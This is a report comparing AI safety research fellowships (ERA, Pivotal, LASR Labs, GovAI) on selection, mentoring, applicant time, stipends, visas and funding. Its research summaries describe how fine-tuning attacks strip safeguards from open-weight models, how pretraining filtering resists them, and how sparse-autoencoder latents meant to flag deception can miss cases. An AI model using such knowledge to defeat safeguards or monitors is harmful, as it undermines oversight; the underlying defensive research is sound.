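ERA still selects fellows before matching them with mentors. It expects the essay questions for winter 2027 to take about two hours, an estimate that proved very optimistic in 2023, and planned to interview roughly the top 20% of applicants. The strongest candidates then have a shorter second interview while ERA contacts their references. According to ERA's *Frequently Asked Questions*, there are 30 to 35 places, usually 8 to 12 in each of the three tracks, and the final decision rests on the application as a whole. Above all, ERA looks for people who can explain how they reached a conclusion and admit what they don't know.

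For the sake of speed, ERA seems to have set aside one lesson of 2023, which was to mark applications one question at a time. That would have meant waiting until the deadline, whereas ERA told applicants for winter 2027 that it would read applications as they came in and make offers as soon as it found suitable people. The change may matter less than it appears to, because the deadline was 13 September and first interviews were due in late September, so ERA could still have compared most candidates side by side. The organisers did act on another lesson, that fellows need longer to arrange visas and travel, by setting the winter 2027 deadline four months before the start.

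After admitting its fellows, ERA asks about their background, goals and initial research ideas, then looks for mentors with the right expertise. Fellows may suggest a mentor, but the research manager makes the final match, and ERA does not guarantee a particular mentor. Of the three methods, this one gives fellows the most control over their research question. The research manager helps them shape it, and the mentor joins once the project has a direction.

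One risk is that ERA admits a fellow whom no available mentor can properly help. A fellow who wants to study the criminal liability of AI companies, for example, needs advice from someone who understands both criminal law and AI, and few such people are likely to have an hour free every week. ERA has about three months between the final interviews and the start of the winter round to find one, and it can sometimes add a further adviser when a project crosses several fields. A mentor may also put less effort into a question that somebody else chose. The fellow, who is usually the least experienced person involved, may also pick a poor question.

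Selecting by subject can also cause a mismatch. In 2023, ERA accepted some people who had applied in several subjects into the one where they had the most experience, although they were more interested in another. ERA was unsure what to do about them. Its current tracks are more closely related than nuclear weapons and biosecurity, two of its earlier subjects, so the same mistake would probably harm a fellow less today.

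#### Pivotal: mentor first

Pivotal used to work in much the same way as ERA. Häberli and Tilman (2025) announced in *Applications Open* on 18 March that applicants would now apply to one or more named mentors. Pivotal looks for mentors with deep expertise who are working on important open questions, in areas where a newcomer could contribute usefully. It expected the change to give projects a sensible scope from the first day, because a mentor who knew the field would already have thought about what was worth doing.

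Applicants for summer 2026 completed a general form and a separate section for each mentor they wanted. Those on the shortlist recorded or attended a short video interview, completed a mentor-specific work task, and had a personal interview. Requirements varied by mentor. One interpretability researcher expected most applicants to have spent more than 40 hours on related work, but also encouraged people from other fields to apply, such as neuroscience postdocs.

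Mentor-first selection gives mentors most of the control over the research question. Applicants choose among the questions on offer and can refine one later, but someone with an original idea that interests none of the listed mentors has little chance. The method also makes mentors likely to choose people who resemble them, because specialists can readily judge a work task by someone in their own field but may be less able to recognise an able outsider.

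The method can also turn away good applicants. Suppose 60 people apply to a famous mentor and six to a less well-known one, and each mentor takes one fellow. The second-best of the 60 may be better than the best of the six, but will be rejected unless they also applied to the other mentor or Pivotal steps in. In 2025, applicants could still get around this by asking Pivotal to find them a mentor, but Pivotal said this was no longer its main focus and strongly recommended that anyone who wanted to be matched also apply to ERA. It evidently thought the two methods suited different people.

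#### LASR Labs: project after arrival

LASR Labs selects fellows through a skills assessment and an interview. It looks for machine-learning engineering experience, a willingness to experiment under uncertainty, and the ability to explain results clearly. For winter 2027, it set an application deadline of 20 September and planned to name supervisors within the next couple of months, so applicants might have had to apply without knowing who would supervise them. Offers were due in November, at least six weeks after the deadline, whereas Pivotal promised decisions within 19 days for its summer 2026 round. An applicant with another offer about to expire may not be able to wait for LASR Labs.

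LASR Labs and its supervisors provide the projects. Fellows compare them in the first week and state their preferences, and staff then sort the fellows into teams. Fellows cannot bring their own projects, but they do not have to commit to a topic after reading only a paragraph about it in an advertisement.

A week is very little time to judge projects. LASR Labs itself warns that learning to recognise a promising one often takes years. Fellows may well rank projects by how exciting the supervisor sounds, and if ten people want the same project, most will have to work on another. Fellows also depend on teammates they did not choose. However, a team can probably still complete its project if one member turns out to be unsuited to the topic, while an individual project at ERA or Pivotal could fail for that reason.

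No one seems to have directly compared how well the three methods work. The success of LASR Labs' papers and Pivotal's reports does not show which method works better, because the two programmes' applicants differ and have different amounts of time. In principle, mentor-first selection should suit people who know which problem they want to work on and can show some relevant skill. ERA's method is better for people with a question of their own or from an unusual profession, if the research managers know enough potential mentors. LASR Labs suits technically strong people who have not yet chosen a topic.

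ERA's method requires the most work from its staff. ERA lists seven research managers for the AI fellowship: two for technical safety, two for technical governance and three for AI governance. With 30 to 35 fellows, that is four to five per manager on average. Two of the seven, Jacob Davies and Jake Charnock, are former ERA fellows, and many of ERA's research managers have been mentors or may become mentors later.

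### Where the mentors work

Most mentors now come from a fairly small group of AI companies, government bodies, universities and non-profits. The clearest example is the LASR Labs call for winter 2027, which names nine current or former supervisors. David Africa, Magda Dubois and Satvik Golechha were at UK AISI. Callum McDougall and Bartosz Cywinski were at Google DeepMind, and Stefan Heimersheim split his time between Google DeepMind and FAR.AI, a research non-profit. Felix Hofstatter worked at Apollo Research. Dmitrii Krasheninnikov had links to the University of Cambridge and Anthropic, and Andrew Draganov worked at Arcadia Impact, to which LASR Labs directs enquiries.

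Pivotal's list for summer 2026 overlaps with this one but covers more policy and biology. In *Pivotal Research Fellowship applications are open (deadline May 3)*, Häberli, Tilman and colleagues (2026) mention UK AISI, Google DeepMind, Apollo, GovAI, Redwood Research (a non-profit that works on AI control) and SecureBio (which works on biosecurity). For Pivotal's biodefence fellowship, tobias h lists mentors from SecureBio, Blueprint and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, and some from Coefficient Giving, so a few fellows have had a grant-maker's employee as a mentor.

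ERA selects its mentors anew for each cohort. Past mentors have come from the University of Cambridge, UK AISI, GovAI, the American think tank RAND, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. ERA also recruits mentors publicly. In its call for summer 2025, it invited anyone interested in mentoring to leave their name and research area.

A mentor at UK AISI or Google DeepMind knows which questions people there are trying to answer and may later recommend a good fellow for a job. But much governance research is about AI companies, and a fellow assessing a company's safety policy would have good reason to prefer a mentor from outside it. Applicants to Pivotal can choose such a mentor themselves, while at ERA the research manager would have to notice the conflict of interest.

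Some mentors serve more than one programme. Heimersheim has been a mentor at Pivotal and a supervisor at LASR Labs. LASR Labs named Robert Kirk of UK AISI among its supervisors for winter 2026, and that summer he and his colleague Alex Souly worked with Cath Ge-Wang, whom ERA lists as a fellow. The programmes therefore compete for some of the same people's time, in a field where ERA sees only "a handful" of mentors.

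The Cambridge programme relied more on neighbouring institutions in 2022, when researchers and affiliates of CSER mentored four of the 24 fellows. That was a sizeable share for a single research centre, though most of the fellows must have had mentors from elsewhere. CSER's researchers were well suited to a programme about many kinds of catastrophe because they studied several of them.

Local expertise also helped to push the programme towards AI. When a reader asked why ERA had narrowed its subject in 2024, the organisers replied that Cambridge was especially strong in AI. They were working closely with the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, David Krueger's AI safety laboratory in the engineering department, and AI researchers at CSER. The fellowship also shared its office with a local AI safety group. A more important reason, they said, was that former fellows in AI had found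 it easier to build careers than those in nuclear or climate work. But because ERA matched fellows with mentors after admission, it could only take on subjects in which it knew mentors, and by 2024 most of the mentors it knew worked in AI.

### How much time applicants spend

Low acceptance rates mean that many people do unpaid work for each place awarded. ERA's figures for 2023 allow a rough calculation. If every application took the 6.8 hours that fellows reported, the total and the cost per place were:

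631 × 6.8 = about 4,290 hours

4,290 ÷ 31 = about 138 hours per place

That is nearly three and a half weeks of full-time work per fellow for an eight-week programme. The 80 half-hour interviews hardly change the result, because they add only 40 hours.

The same sum for Pivotal in 2026 gives a much lower figure. A rate of 3% means about 33 applications per place. Pivotal expected most people to finish the main form in under an hour and each mentor's section in 15 to 30 minutes, so an application to one or two mentors might take an hour and a half:

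(1 ÷ 0.03) × 1.5 = about 50 hours per place

Both estimates depend on shaky assumptions. ERA's average comes from 17 people, whose answers varied so much that the true average for fellows could plausibly be anywhere from about four to ten hours. That would put the total time applicants spend per place between roughly 80 and 200 hours. Successful applicants may also have taken more care than the rest. Those who applied in two subjects could presumably reuse some of their answers, and if each of the 556 people spent 6.8 hours in total, the figure falls to 122 hours per place. The estimate for Pivotal leaves out the work task and both interviews, which only shortlisted candidates complete but which could take each of them several hours.

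The largest problem is that ERA's figure is what applicants reported afterwards, while Pivotal's is what the organisers expected. ERA had expected two hours, which would have made its total about 41 hours per place, slightly less than Pivotal's. If Pivotal's applicants overran by as much as ERA's did, they would take about five hours each, or 170 hours per place. So the two totals don't show that applying to Pivotal wastes less of people's time, although its form is probably shorter. A survey of Pivotal's applicants, including the rejected ones, would answer the question fairly cheaply.

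#### Pivotal's calculator

Pivotal has also tried to help individuals decide whether applying is worth their while. Its organisers worried that a rate of about 3.5%, their estimate at the time, was putting off strong candidates, so they published a simple calculator of expected value. This is the average result of a gamble, with each outcome weighted by its probability. The user enters an hourly value for their time, the hours the application will take, their chance of success, and the income they would earn if they did not do the fellowship. They also put a price on the fellowship's other benefits, such as contacts, career prospects and the good they hope to do. The calculator adds £10 for what anyone learns by applying. Pivotal's worked examples fit this formula:

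Expected value = chance × (financial value of the fellowship + other benefits − income given up) + £10 − cost of applying

For example, an undergraduate with a 2% chance of selection might value an hour at £20 and need four hours to apply. The fellowship is worth £7,500 in money and £8,000 in other benefits, but the student would give up £3,000 from part-time work. The expected value of applying is 0.02 × £12,500 + £10 − £80, or £180, so the student should apply even with a below-average chance.

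The result is much closer to break-even for someone already in a professional job. The applicant in Pivotal's second example has a 10% chance of a place, would give up £16,000 in salary, values an hour at £60 and puts the other benefits at £10,000. If the application takes three hours, an ordinary place has an expected value of minus £20. Cutting the application to two hours raises that to £40. Valuing the other benefits at £10,600 instead has the same effect, and that difference is far too small for anyone to judge. For applicants like this, the calculator's result mostly reflects how they already felt about changing career. Pivotal admits that the other benefits are the largest part of the value and very hard to estimate.

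An applicant who had found the low rates discouraging objected that the model was too optimistic, since many people already send out as many applications as they can manage and time spent on Pivotal comes out of applications with better odds. Chances are probably also very uneven, with a few exceptional candidates likely to get in and most others having almost no chance. Most rejected applicants also receive no feedback, so they learn little. Pivotal replied that users can account for such drawbacks, including the unpleasantness of rejection, by raising the hourly value of their time. This is true, but it doesn't help applicants who can't tell whether they are among the few with a good chance, and Pivotal itself considers the chance of success the hardest number to estimate.

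The calculator also measures only the applicant's own gain. The number of places is roughly fixed, so a person who gets in usually displaces somebody else, as Pivotal acknowledges. The field gains only if the new person is better than the one displaced, and it loses the hours everyone spends applying either way. Applying can therefore make sense for each of 800 people even when the field would have done nearly as well with 400 applications.

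Pivotal decided to shorten its application form for summer 2026 after working through the numbers. It had previously estimated that most applicants would need two to four hours, and a single mentor's section could take up to 90 minutes. At an acceptance rate of 3.5%, that came to between 57 and 114 applicant hours per place. Pivotal also raised its reward for recommending a successful candidate from $100 in 2025 to $1,000. Both changes should attract more applicants. If twice as many people applied and each spent half as long, the total hours per place would stay the same.

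## From research question to finished paper

A fellow at LASR Labs works with two or three teammates and has 13 weeks to submit a paper. An ERA fellow has ten weeks for an individual project, which can end in either a policy report or a scientific paper.

### Thirteen weeks at LASR Labs

LASR Labs calls the opening week "week 0" because the teams have not yet begun their own research. Fellows study a handful of candidate projects, and staff help them judge how each might reduce the risk from AI. LASR Labs argues that this is worth a week because two equally well-executed projects can differ enormously in how much they matter. Staff then sort the fellows into teams, which have 12 weeks for experiments and writing. During those weeks, staff run workshops on writing and engineering, coach fellows on their careers and hold teams to their plans. For summer 2026, LASR Labs added guidance on automating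 research work.

Every team has to submit a preprint, a workshop paper or a conference paper. A preprint is a paper put online before anyone has reviewed it, so a team can meet the requirement without any reviewer's approval. A workshop paper goes to a smaller meeting attached to a conference, usually with a lower bar for acceptance, and a conference paper has to satisfy the main event's reviewers.

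In practice, most teams have done better than that. According to LASR Labs, four of the five groups in 2023 had papers accepted by workshops at NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, or by another conference, ICLR. All five papers from 2024 were accepted by NeurIPS workshops, as were half of those from spring 2025 by NeurIPS itself or its workshops (LASR Labs does not separate the two). LASR Labs also reports three papers at the main NeurIPS conference in 2025, one of them an oral presentation, and a best-paper award at a workshop of a third conference, ICML. The team behind the oral presentation worked together in summer 2024, so at most two of the three papers came from the 2025 teams.

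### A tool that misses what it seems to detect

The 2024 team studied a popular method for finding out what goes on inside a language model. The model turns each word it reads into a long list of numbers, called an activation, and researchers want to know which concepts those numbers encode. A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network that tries to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few components, called latents. Ideally, each latent stands for one concept that people can recognise, such as "this word starts with S". Training pushes the autoencoder to rebuild the activation accurately while using as few latents as possible. In a common version, it minimises

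reconstruction error + λ × (total strength of the active latents)

where λ sets how heavily the training penalises each extra bit of activity.

*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) found that this penalty can make latents unreliable. For example, the autoencoder could represent the word "short" with two latents, one for "starts with S" and one for "short". But "short" always starts with S, so the autoencoder can instead include the information about the letter in the "short" latent, leave the other latent off, and rebuild the activation just as well.

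Suppose the two concepts correspond to perpendicular directions of length 1. Two separate latents, each active at strength 1, incur a total penalty of 2λ. A single latent pointing midway between the two directions needs a strength of √2 to produce the same sum, so its penalty is only about 1.41λ. The team called the effect "feature absorption".

First letters made a good test because the right answer is always clear. The team mainly used Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, and autoencoders Google DeepMind had released for it. In one of these, latent 6510 seemed to detect words starting with S. It scored 0.81 on a scale where 1 means no false alarms and no misses, but it stayed off for "short", and latent 1085 came on instead. Switching off latent 1085 greatly weakened the model's preference for S as the first letter. When the team first removed only the "starts with S" part of that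 latent, switching it off had little effect, which indicated that the information about the letter had moved into latent 1085.

The team found absorption in every one of the hundreds of language-model autoencoders it tested. Larger autoencoders and stronger pressure to use few latents made it more common, and no setting eliminated it. This matters for safety because someone might use a latent that tracks deception as an alarm. The latent could look reliable on most examples yet fail to activate in cases that a more specific latent had absorbed.

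It is much less certain how often this happens with concepts like deception, since the main experiments covered only spelling. The team's measure also stops working in the later layers of Gemma, where the model has already moved the information about the letter elsewhere. Dvorak later applied two measures of absorption to a different property, whether a word has a capital letter, in *Does the standard SAE feature-absorption metric over-report?* The more widely used measure reported a modest amount of absorption, while the one that checks for an effect on the model's behaviour reported none.

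LASR Labs contributed most of the team and the time. All four lead authors listed it as their affiliation, and they credit the programme with producing the paper. The first version appeared in September 2024, the month the round ended. It did not establish the cause of absorption. *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs*, a follow-up the next month, tested the team's hypothesis on artificial data. In the final paper's version of this experiment, the autoencoder recovered four invented features perfectly as long as they occurred independently. When the team made one feature occur only alongside another, absorption appeared. The final paper also includes a mathematical proof.

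The 12 weeks were enough for the discovery and a first paper, but not for the explanation. Chanin and colleagues took the paper to a NeurIPS workshop in 2024 and presented it at the main conference on 4 December 2025, more than 14 months after the round finished. By then others were building on the result, including members of MATS's winter 2024–25 cohort, who gave their own proof in *Sparsity is the enemy of feature extraction ft absorption*.

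### Eight to ten weeks on an individual project

An ERA fellow's project starts before the fellow reaches Cambridge. In 2023, a research manager typically spent one to three hours meeting with each fellow beforehand, and another hour or two reading. The manager and fellow discussed the project's "theory of change", the steps by which its findings could reduce a risk. This was especially useful when a project later changed direction, because the fellow could check the plan to see which assumption had failed. A Pivotal fellow usually needs less preparation because they applied to a mentor who already had a question in mind.

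In their first week at ERA in 2023, fellows attended two days of introductory talks and worked on an abstract. In the second week, each fellow and their manager discussed the midpoint presentation, how the fellow's goals had changed since arrival, and what to deliver by the following week. After the presentation in week 5, fellows increasingly wanted to be left alone to do research. They finished with a symposium and a written piece in week 8, and the manager spent an hour or two commenting on the piece. ERA's programme is now two weeks longer. At Pivotal, fellows meet separately with their mentor and their research manager every week for nine weeks.

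### What a research manager does

The mentor knows the subject and can tell a fellow that someone has already run an experiment or that an argument is flawed. The research manager's main concern is whether the project will get finished. Tilman Räuker and Gideon Futerman, who reviewed ERA's research management in 2023, found that agreeing the next week's goals helped to catch over-optimistic plans, such as one that wrongly assumed a software library already contained the code the project needed.

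Managers can also intervene when a fellow and mentor aren't communicating well, introduce the fellow to other researchers and discuss what to do after the programme. Some of ERA's managers reassured fellows who doubted that they deserved their places. Mentors could do any of this, but most have full-time jobs elsewhere and only a short meeting to discuss the research.

By ERA's figures, a manager spent between 1.5 and 4.5 hours a week on each fellow. The weekly meeting took an hour and preparing for it half an hour. Comments on drafts took up to half an hour more, conversations about ideas and careers up to an hour, and informal chats and messages up to an hour and a half. ERA's managers now have four or five fellows each on average, which would bring the total to between 6 and about 22 hours a week.

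GovAI assigns more fellows to each manager. *Research Manager (UK Fellowships)*, a GovAI job advertisement, specifies 10 to 15 fellows per manager and a weekly meeting with each. Even at ERA's minimum of 1.5 hours per fellow, that would take 15 to 22.5 hours a week before the manager read any drafts. GovAI makes supervisors mainly responsible for feedback on the work, while managers help fellows with goals, timelines and finding a job.

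Pivotal's managers have probably lost some of their influence over the research. When hiring for its first winter round, Pivotal wanted people who would refine proposals and pair fellows with mentors. Applicants now choose their mentors, so much of that work happens before a manager gets involved.

Most of ERA's 2023 fellows who answered an anonymous survey rated the managers highly. They liked having somebody to question their plans and give quick feedback, though most found their mentors much more useful on the subject itself. Some thought the managers were too junior. Others wanted clearer expectations or more reminders of the ambitious goals they had started with, and one felt their manager wasn't very invested in the project. Räuker and Futerman warned that dissatisfied fellows may have been less likely to respond.

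### Why fellows learned more facts than skills

ERA's organisers also reviewed their teaching that year. The programme opened with two days of talks on existential risk, mostly by researchers from CSER, on subjects from the history and ethics of the field to how to do a literature review. Newcomers benefited most, and the talks led some fellows to choose or change their research questions. Over the eight weeks, ERA held 34 speaker events, more than half of them in the first three weeks. In the third week, fellows went to Oxford, where they met researchers such as Eric Drexler of the Future of Humanity Institute.

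There were also four discussion groups, on existential risk in general, AI, nuclear weapons and biological catastrophes. ERA paid for dinner at groups that fellows organised themselves. Almost every event drew people from several subjects, and the organisers thought this helped fellows argue about basic questions without feeling that ERA had an official view.

Afterwards, fellows gave an average score of 8.4 out of 10 for the knowledge they had gained but only 7.1 for research skills. The organisers explained that they had tried to teach research methods but had not done it very well. Different projects need different skills, so someone working on the mathematical theory of AI agents and someone analysing treaties on extreme risks would have little use for the same workshop. The organisers also thought the field had too little training in good research methods for existential risk, so they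 couldn't simply borrow a course.

The list of events supports this. Only about six of the 34 taught a method, such as forecasting or writing, and most of the rest were about a particular danger or institution. But the teaching may not explain the whole gap. A newcomer can learn a great deal from a good one-hour talk, whereas learning to design a study takes practice and usually a few failures, which are hard to fit into eight weeks. Fellows who arrived with research experience also had less to gain. And the scores measure how satisfied people were rather than how much their research improved.

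The events scored 7.7. Most complaints were about last-minute arrangements, and one fellow gave the quality of the events 9 and their organisation 2. ERA had planned to move from teaching towards networking as the summer went on, but this largely failed, partly because guests are hard to find in August. The organisers concluded that visits to other research groups might work better than general networking events. They also regretted not sharing more of the talks, many of which were online and would have been easy to open to other programmes.

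### Training a model without dangerous knowledge

One of the most substantial papers with a link to ERA is *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, August 2025), on making open-weight models safer. Anyone can download such a model and train it further, and the developer can't recall the copies. Developers usually add safeguards after the main training, but an attacker can typically undo these with a few hundred steps of further training, because the model still contains the dangerous knowledge. The team instead tried to stop the model from acquiring that knowledge.

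The team focused on biology relevant to weapons. A program first searched the training documents for suspicious terms, such as "pathogen", and cleared about 92% of the documents. The simplest version of the filter removed the rest. In another version, used for the final phase of training, a small language model reviewed the flagged documents and kept those that looked harmless. The filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training. The team then trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on the filtered text and one on the unfiltered text.

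It was hard to measure what the model didn't know. The standard multiple-choice test had four options per question, so guessing should score 25%, but always picking the longest answer scored 46%. The team dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and also ran a version that never showed the model the options side by side.

The filtered models knew far less about the dangerous material and did about as well as the unfiltered one on general knowledge. To imitate an attacker, the researchers then trained them for up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with the best existing safeguards. Even training on ordinary Wikipedia text weakened circuit breaking, one of those existing safeguards, but it made no difference to the filtered models.

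Filtering has a serious weakness, however. A filtered model can still use dangerous information from a document it is given, for example through a search tool. Circuit breaking, which disrupts the model's processing of harmful topics, helped with this, but no combination of defences stopped an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the document. The team had expected adding false biology to the training data to help, but it did not.

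Even 10,000 steps is not many for a determined attacker. The team's main hope is that attackers would struggle to get good training material, since the relatively harmless biology, chemistry and computer-security material used for its tests had cost more than $200,000 to prepare. The models were also small and had not been trained for conversation, so the results may not carry over to the most capable systems.

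ERA played a limited part in this project. It partly funded Kyle O'Brien, who led the filtering and the main training. Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, the research group where O'Brien worked, had the original idea, and several of the ten authors were at UK AISI. Other organisations provided the computing. The project had probably started well before ERA's summer round, because training several models from scratch takes a long time.

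In ERA's *Alumni outcomes*, a 2025 fellow, presumably O'Brien, says the programme had "a big counterfactual impact" on the paper and on how the team publicised it. The fellow says advice from a research manager, speakers and other fellows led the team to focus more on reaching people at the leading AI companies. This is a believable account of what a research manager can add to a project that already has expert scientists. But ERA chose the testimonials on the page, and nobody can say how many people at those companies would have read the paper anyway.

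### Extensions

Both papers took longer than a fellowship lasts, and the programmes have increasingly paid people to stay on. In spring 2025, Pivotal Research hoped only to explore extensions for particularly strong projects. A year later, Häberli and colleagues were offering up to six months of funding, mentoring and office space, and called extensions a substantial part of the fellowship. A six-month extension is nearly three times as long as the original nine weeks. ERA offers its top fellows full-time, funded positions as "Research Scholars" for six months or more.

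Pivotal has published two figures for the share of extension applicants who are accepted. In November 2025 the figure was about 70%, sometimes worded as if 70% of all recent fellows had continued, but Harvard FAS Career Services' *Pivotal Research AI Safety Research Fellow Senior Research Fellow* specifies 70% of those who applied. In April 2026, Pivotal put the extension acceptance rate for its latest cohort at about 90%. A notice reposted by Opportunity Desk (2026) combines the two as "70–90% of fellows who applied".

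The rise from 70% to 90% does not necessarily mean that more people stayed. If 20 fellows in a cohort of 25 applied and 90% succeeded, 18 would continue, or 72% of the cohort. If only ten applied, nine would continue, or 36%. Pivotal would need to publish how many fellows applied for extensions to settle this. An extension is much easier to get than a place on the fellowship, which about 3% of applicants get.

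Neither Pivotal nor ERA explains in any detail why extensions have grown. The most likely reason is that nine or ten weeks are too few to finish ambitious research. MATS has had a larger extension programme, with 70 to 80 fellows in recent cohorts. According to *Program Manager*, a MATS job advertisement, fellows typically finish the extension with at least one publication at a major machine-learning conference and a position to go to next. MATS picks its strongest fellows for the extension, so some would have published without the extra months. But large conferences take months to review a paper, and a fellow who has to find other work in the meantime may never make the changes reviewers ask for.

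Extensions also let a programme put off a difficult judgement. At selection, the organisers have to rely mainly on written applications, interviews and, at Pivotal, a work task. After nine weeks they have seen the person work, and can give a much larger sum to the projects that are going well. But each extended fellow uses money and a desk that could have gone to somebody new.

### Teams, individuals and the pressure to publish

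Four people working for 12 weeks can put 48 weeks of work into a paper, compared with nine or ten for a fellow working alone. LASR Labs' papers are therefore probably more substantial than the average individual report, so their success with reviewers is weak evidence that teamwork is more efficient. The comparison is closer per person, since LASR Labs produced five papers from about 20 people in 2024, while most Pivotal fellows finish a paper or report of their own.

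Teams probably help beginners to keep going, since a person who is stuck can ask a teammate the same morning instead of waiting for a weekly meeting. LASR Labs recommends its programme to people who like being accountable to a group. But an employer can't easily tell who did what on a team paper. The absorption paper, for example, has four lead authors with equal credit. A fellow with an individual report can show that the question, analysis and writing were largely their own.

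Fellows with individual projects can still work with others. O'Brien held an individual fellowship at ERA while working with nine co-authors elsewhere, and the paper lists what each of them did. This may combine the advantages of individual and team projects for someone who already has collaborators, but most people applying to a first fellowship do not.

The case for a fixed paper target is that it forces people to finish and gives them something a stranger can assess, which is useful for anyone applying for technical jobs. But a team that discovers in week 8 that its question wasn't very important still has to submit something, and has little time to start again. LASR Labs' week 0 reduces that risk but doesn't remove it. The target may also favour questions that experiments can answer quickly over those that matter more.

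ERA's fellows have more freedom to change the direction of their research, and several did so in 2023. But some of that year's fellows wanted more help with setting realistic goals and managing their time. GovAI's compromise is to give fellows two weeks to explore before they commit to a project.

For most governance research, an academic paper would be the wrong target. A ministry drafting a rule this spring can't use a paper that reaches a conference next year, and a short memo may help it far more. The case for a paper is stronger in technical work, and a deadline need not rule out unexpected findings. The absorption team apparently set out to measure how well latents match recognisable concepts, and whether changing an autoencoder's size or sparsity would help. It found absorption while trying to explain why the latents did so badly.

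## What a place costs and who pays

In their latest rounds, the three main programmes and GovAI offer fellows about £670 to £1,150 a week, plus a desk, meals and travel.

| Programme and round | Stipend | Weeks | Per week | Other support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERA, winter 2027 | £10,000 | 10 | £1,000 | Meals in working hours, travel, visa support, computing |
| LASR Labs, winter 2027 | £15,000 | 13 | £1,154 | Food, flights, visa support |
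| Pivotal (Häberli and colleagues), summer 2026 | £6,000, or £8,000 for senior fellows | 9 | £667 or £889 | Weekday meals, travel, computing, £2,000 towards housing for people from outside London |
| GovAI, winter 2027 | £12,000 | 12 | £1,000 | Weekday lunches, travel to London, visa sponsorship |

LASR Labs has only recently become the highest-paying programme per week. It offered £11,000 for summer 2026, or about £846 a week, after raising its stipend by 36% in one round. Pivotal raised its stipend from £5,000 in summer 2025 to at least £6,000 by the following winter. Neither organisation has explained its increase, but competition for staff may be one reason. In the *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), the head of Coefficient Giving, the programmes' largest known funder, writes that some people it tries to hire could earn millions of dollars a year working on safety at AI companies. Coefficient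 Giving was considering better pay for its own staff and expected to help other AI safety organisations do the same.

Housing narrows the gap between the programmes. A Pivotal fellow who moves to London gets £8,000 including the housing money, or £889 a week, and a senior fellow gets £1,111. ERA's offer is less clear. Its description of the fellowship mentions travel, meals and visa support, but on its home page ERA also promises to cover lodging. If it does, its fellows are probably better off than LASR Labs', because ten weeks' rent could easily take a fifth or more of a £10,000 stipend. The most generous offer in Cambridge may be from a more specialised programme at LawAI, a research institute for law and AI, which pays its winter 2027 fellows £1,000 a week plus £7,000 if they have to move to the city.

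Computing is a cost mainly for technical fellows, who may have to rent chips for their experiments. Pivotal Research budgeted at least £2,500 per fellow for this in early 2026. Adding the basic stipend and housing money brings the total to £10,500 before travel and meals. Someone with an established career can still lose money by taking part, as the professional in Pivotal's calculator example would.

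### Visas

LASR Labs uses the Government Authorised Exchange route, a temporary work visa, to support fellows who have no right to work in Britain. According to the Home Office's *Workers and Temporary Workers*, the route covers work experience, training, and research or a fellowship through an approved exchange scheme. An organisation called the "overarching sponsor" administers each scheme, so a small programme may not need to set up its own scheme.

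A fellow first needs a reference number from the sponsor. Applicants must usually also have at least £1,270 in savings, and the job must pay at least the minimum wage, according to the government's *Government Authorised Exchange visa (Temporary Work)*. The LASR Labs stipend should meet the pay requirement, as it works out at almost £29 an hour for a 40-hour week. The *Immigration Rules Appendix Temporary Work Government Authorised Exchange* allows fellows to stay for up to 12 or 24 months, depending on the scheme, and to bring a partner and children. Time on this visa does not lead to permanent settlement.

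GovAI sponsors three-month temporary work visas but does not say which visa route it uses. Applicants have to stay for some time in the country where they apply, which could be awkward for anyone travelling or living abroad.

Pivotal Research offers help, including money, but makes fellows responsible for getting their own documents. Its guidance doesn't cover people who plan to stay longer than six months or take other work in Britain on the same entry, or who have a criminal record or a previous refusal. A fellow who completes the nine weeks and then a six-month extension would stay for about eight months, so the fellows Pivotal most wants to keep may need separate advice.

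### The grants to the Cambridge programme

Most of the traceable money came through Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. It recommends grants, and its partners pay them. The largest partner is Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz.

The Cambridge programme has received a grant for each year since 2022, but the funder has changed some of the amounts after publishing them.

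| Grant | Amount first published | Latest amount |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Probably nearly $750,000 | $509,543 |
| 2023 | £815,760 ($1,014,116) | £661,720 ($822,620) |
| 2024 | £809,000 ($1,015,101) | £809,000 ($832,814) |
| 2025 | £1,876,458 ($2,344,072) | No change known |

The clearest revision is to the 2023 grant. Open Philanthropy originally reported the larger figure and notes that it updated the amount in April 2025.

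The figures for 2024 are inconsistent. Good Ventures' *Existential Risk Alliance* lists £809,000 as worth $1,015,101, or about $1.25 to the pound. Open Philanthropy later listed the same amount in pounds but valued it at $832,814, or $1.03 to the pound. At the original exchange rate, $832,814 is about £664,000. Most likely, the funder reduced this grant too and updated only the dollar figure.

The 2022 grant may also have been reduced. Open Philanthropy lists it as $509,543, but the EA Forum entry on the programme, which cites the funder's grants database, put the total at nearly $750,000 in July 2022 and about $1.75 million in December 2023. Subtracting the 2023 grant as first published from the later total leaves about $736,000 for 2022. The funder has not explained any of these changes. ERA may have spent less than it budgeted and returned the rest, or had it deducted.

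### A rough grant per fellow

Cohort sizes are known for the first two of these grants, so it is possible to work out a grant per fellow:

2022: $509,543 ÷ 24 = about $21,000

2023: $822,620 ÷ 31 = about $26,500

The revised figures suggest a rise of a quarter, even though the 2023 round was two weeks shorter. The amounts first published give about $31,000 and $33,000, a much smaller rise. The revised figures are probably closer to what ERA spent, though it is hard to be sure without its accounts.

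Good Ventures' *Pivotal Research — Summer Research Fellowship (2024)* records $395,608 for Pivotal's summer 2024 round, which had 15 fellows. That is about $26,400 per fellow, almost the same as ERA's figure a year earlier.

None of these figures is the full cost of a place. Other donors may have contributed, and the grants may not cover the time of mentors whom another employer pays. Fellows also give up whatever they would have earned elsewhere. But part of a grant may pay for work that benefits later cohorts, such as building a network of mentors.

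Dividing the 2025 grant by the number of fellows makes even less sense. Open Philanthropy's *ERA AI Fellowships 2025* says the money was for two fellowship programmes and a conference on technical AI governance, but gives no separate amount for each. If the two programmes had 60 fellows in total, for example, the amount left per fellow would be about £29,600 if the conference cost £100,000, and about £24,600 if it cost £400,000.

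### Pivotal, LASR Labs and the shared office

Open Philanthropy also funded the other two programmes. In May 2023 it made two grants totalling $286,500 to the Swiss programme, which later became Pivotal. After the 2024 grant, it made a larger one of £663,000 ($836,507) for Pivotal's fellowships. These grants total about $1.5 million.

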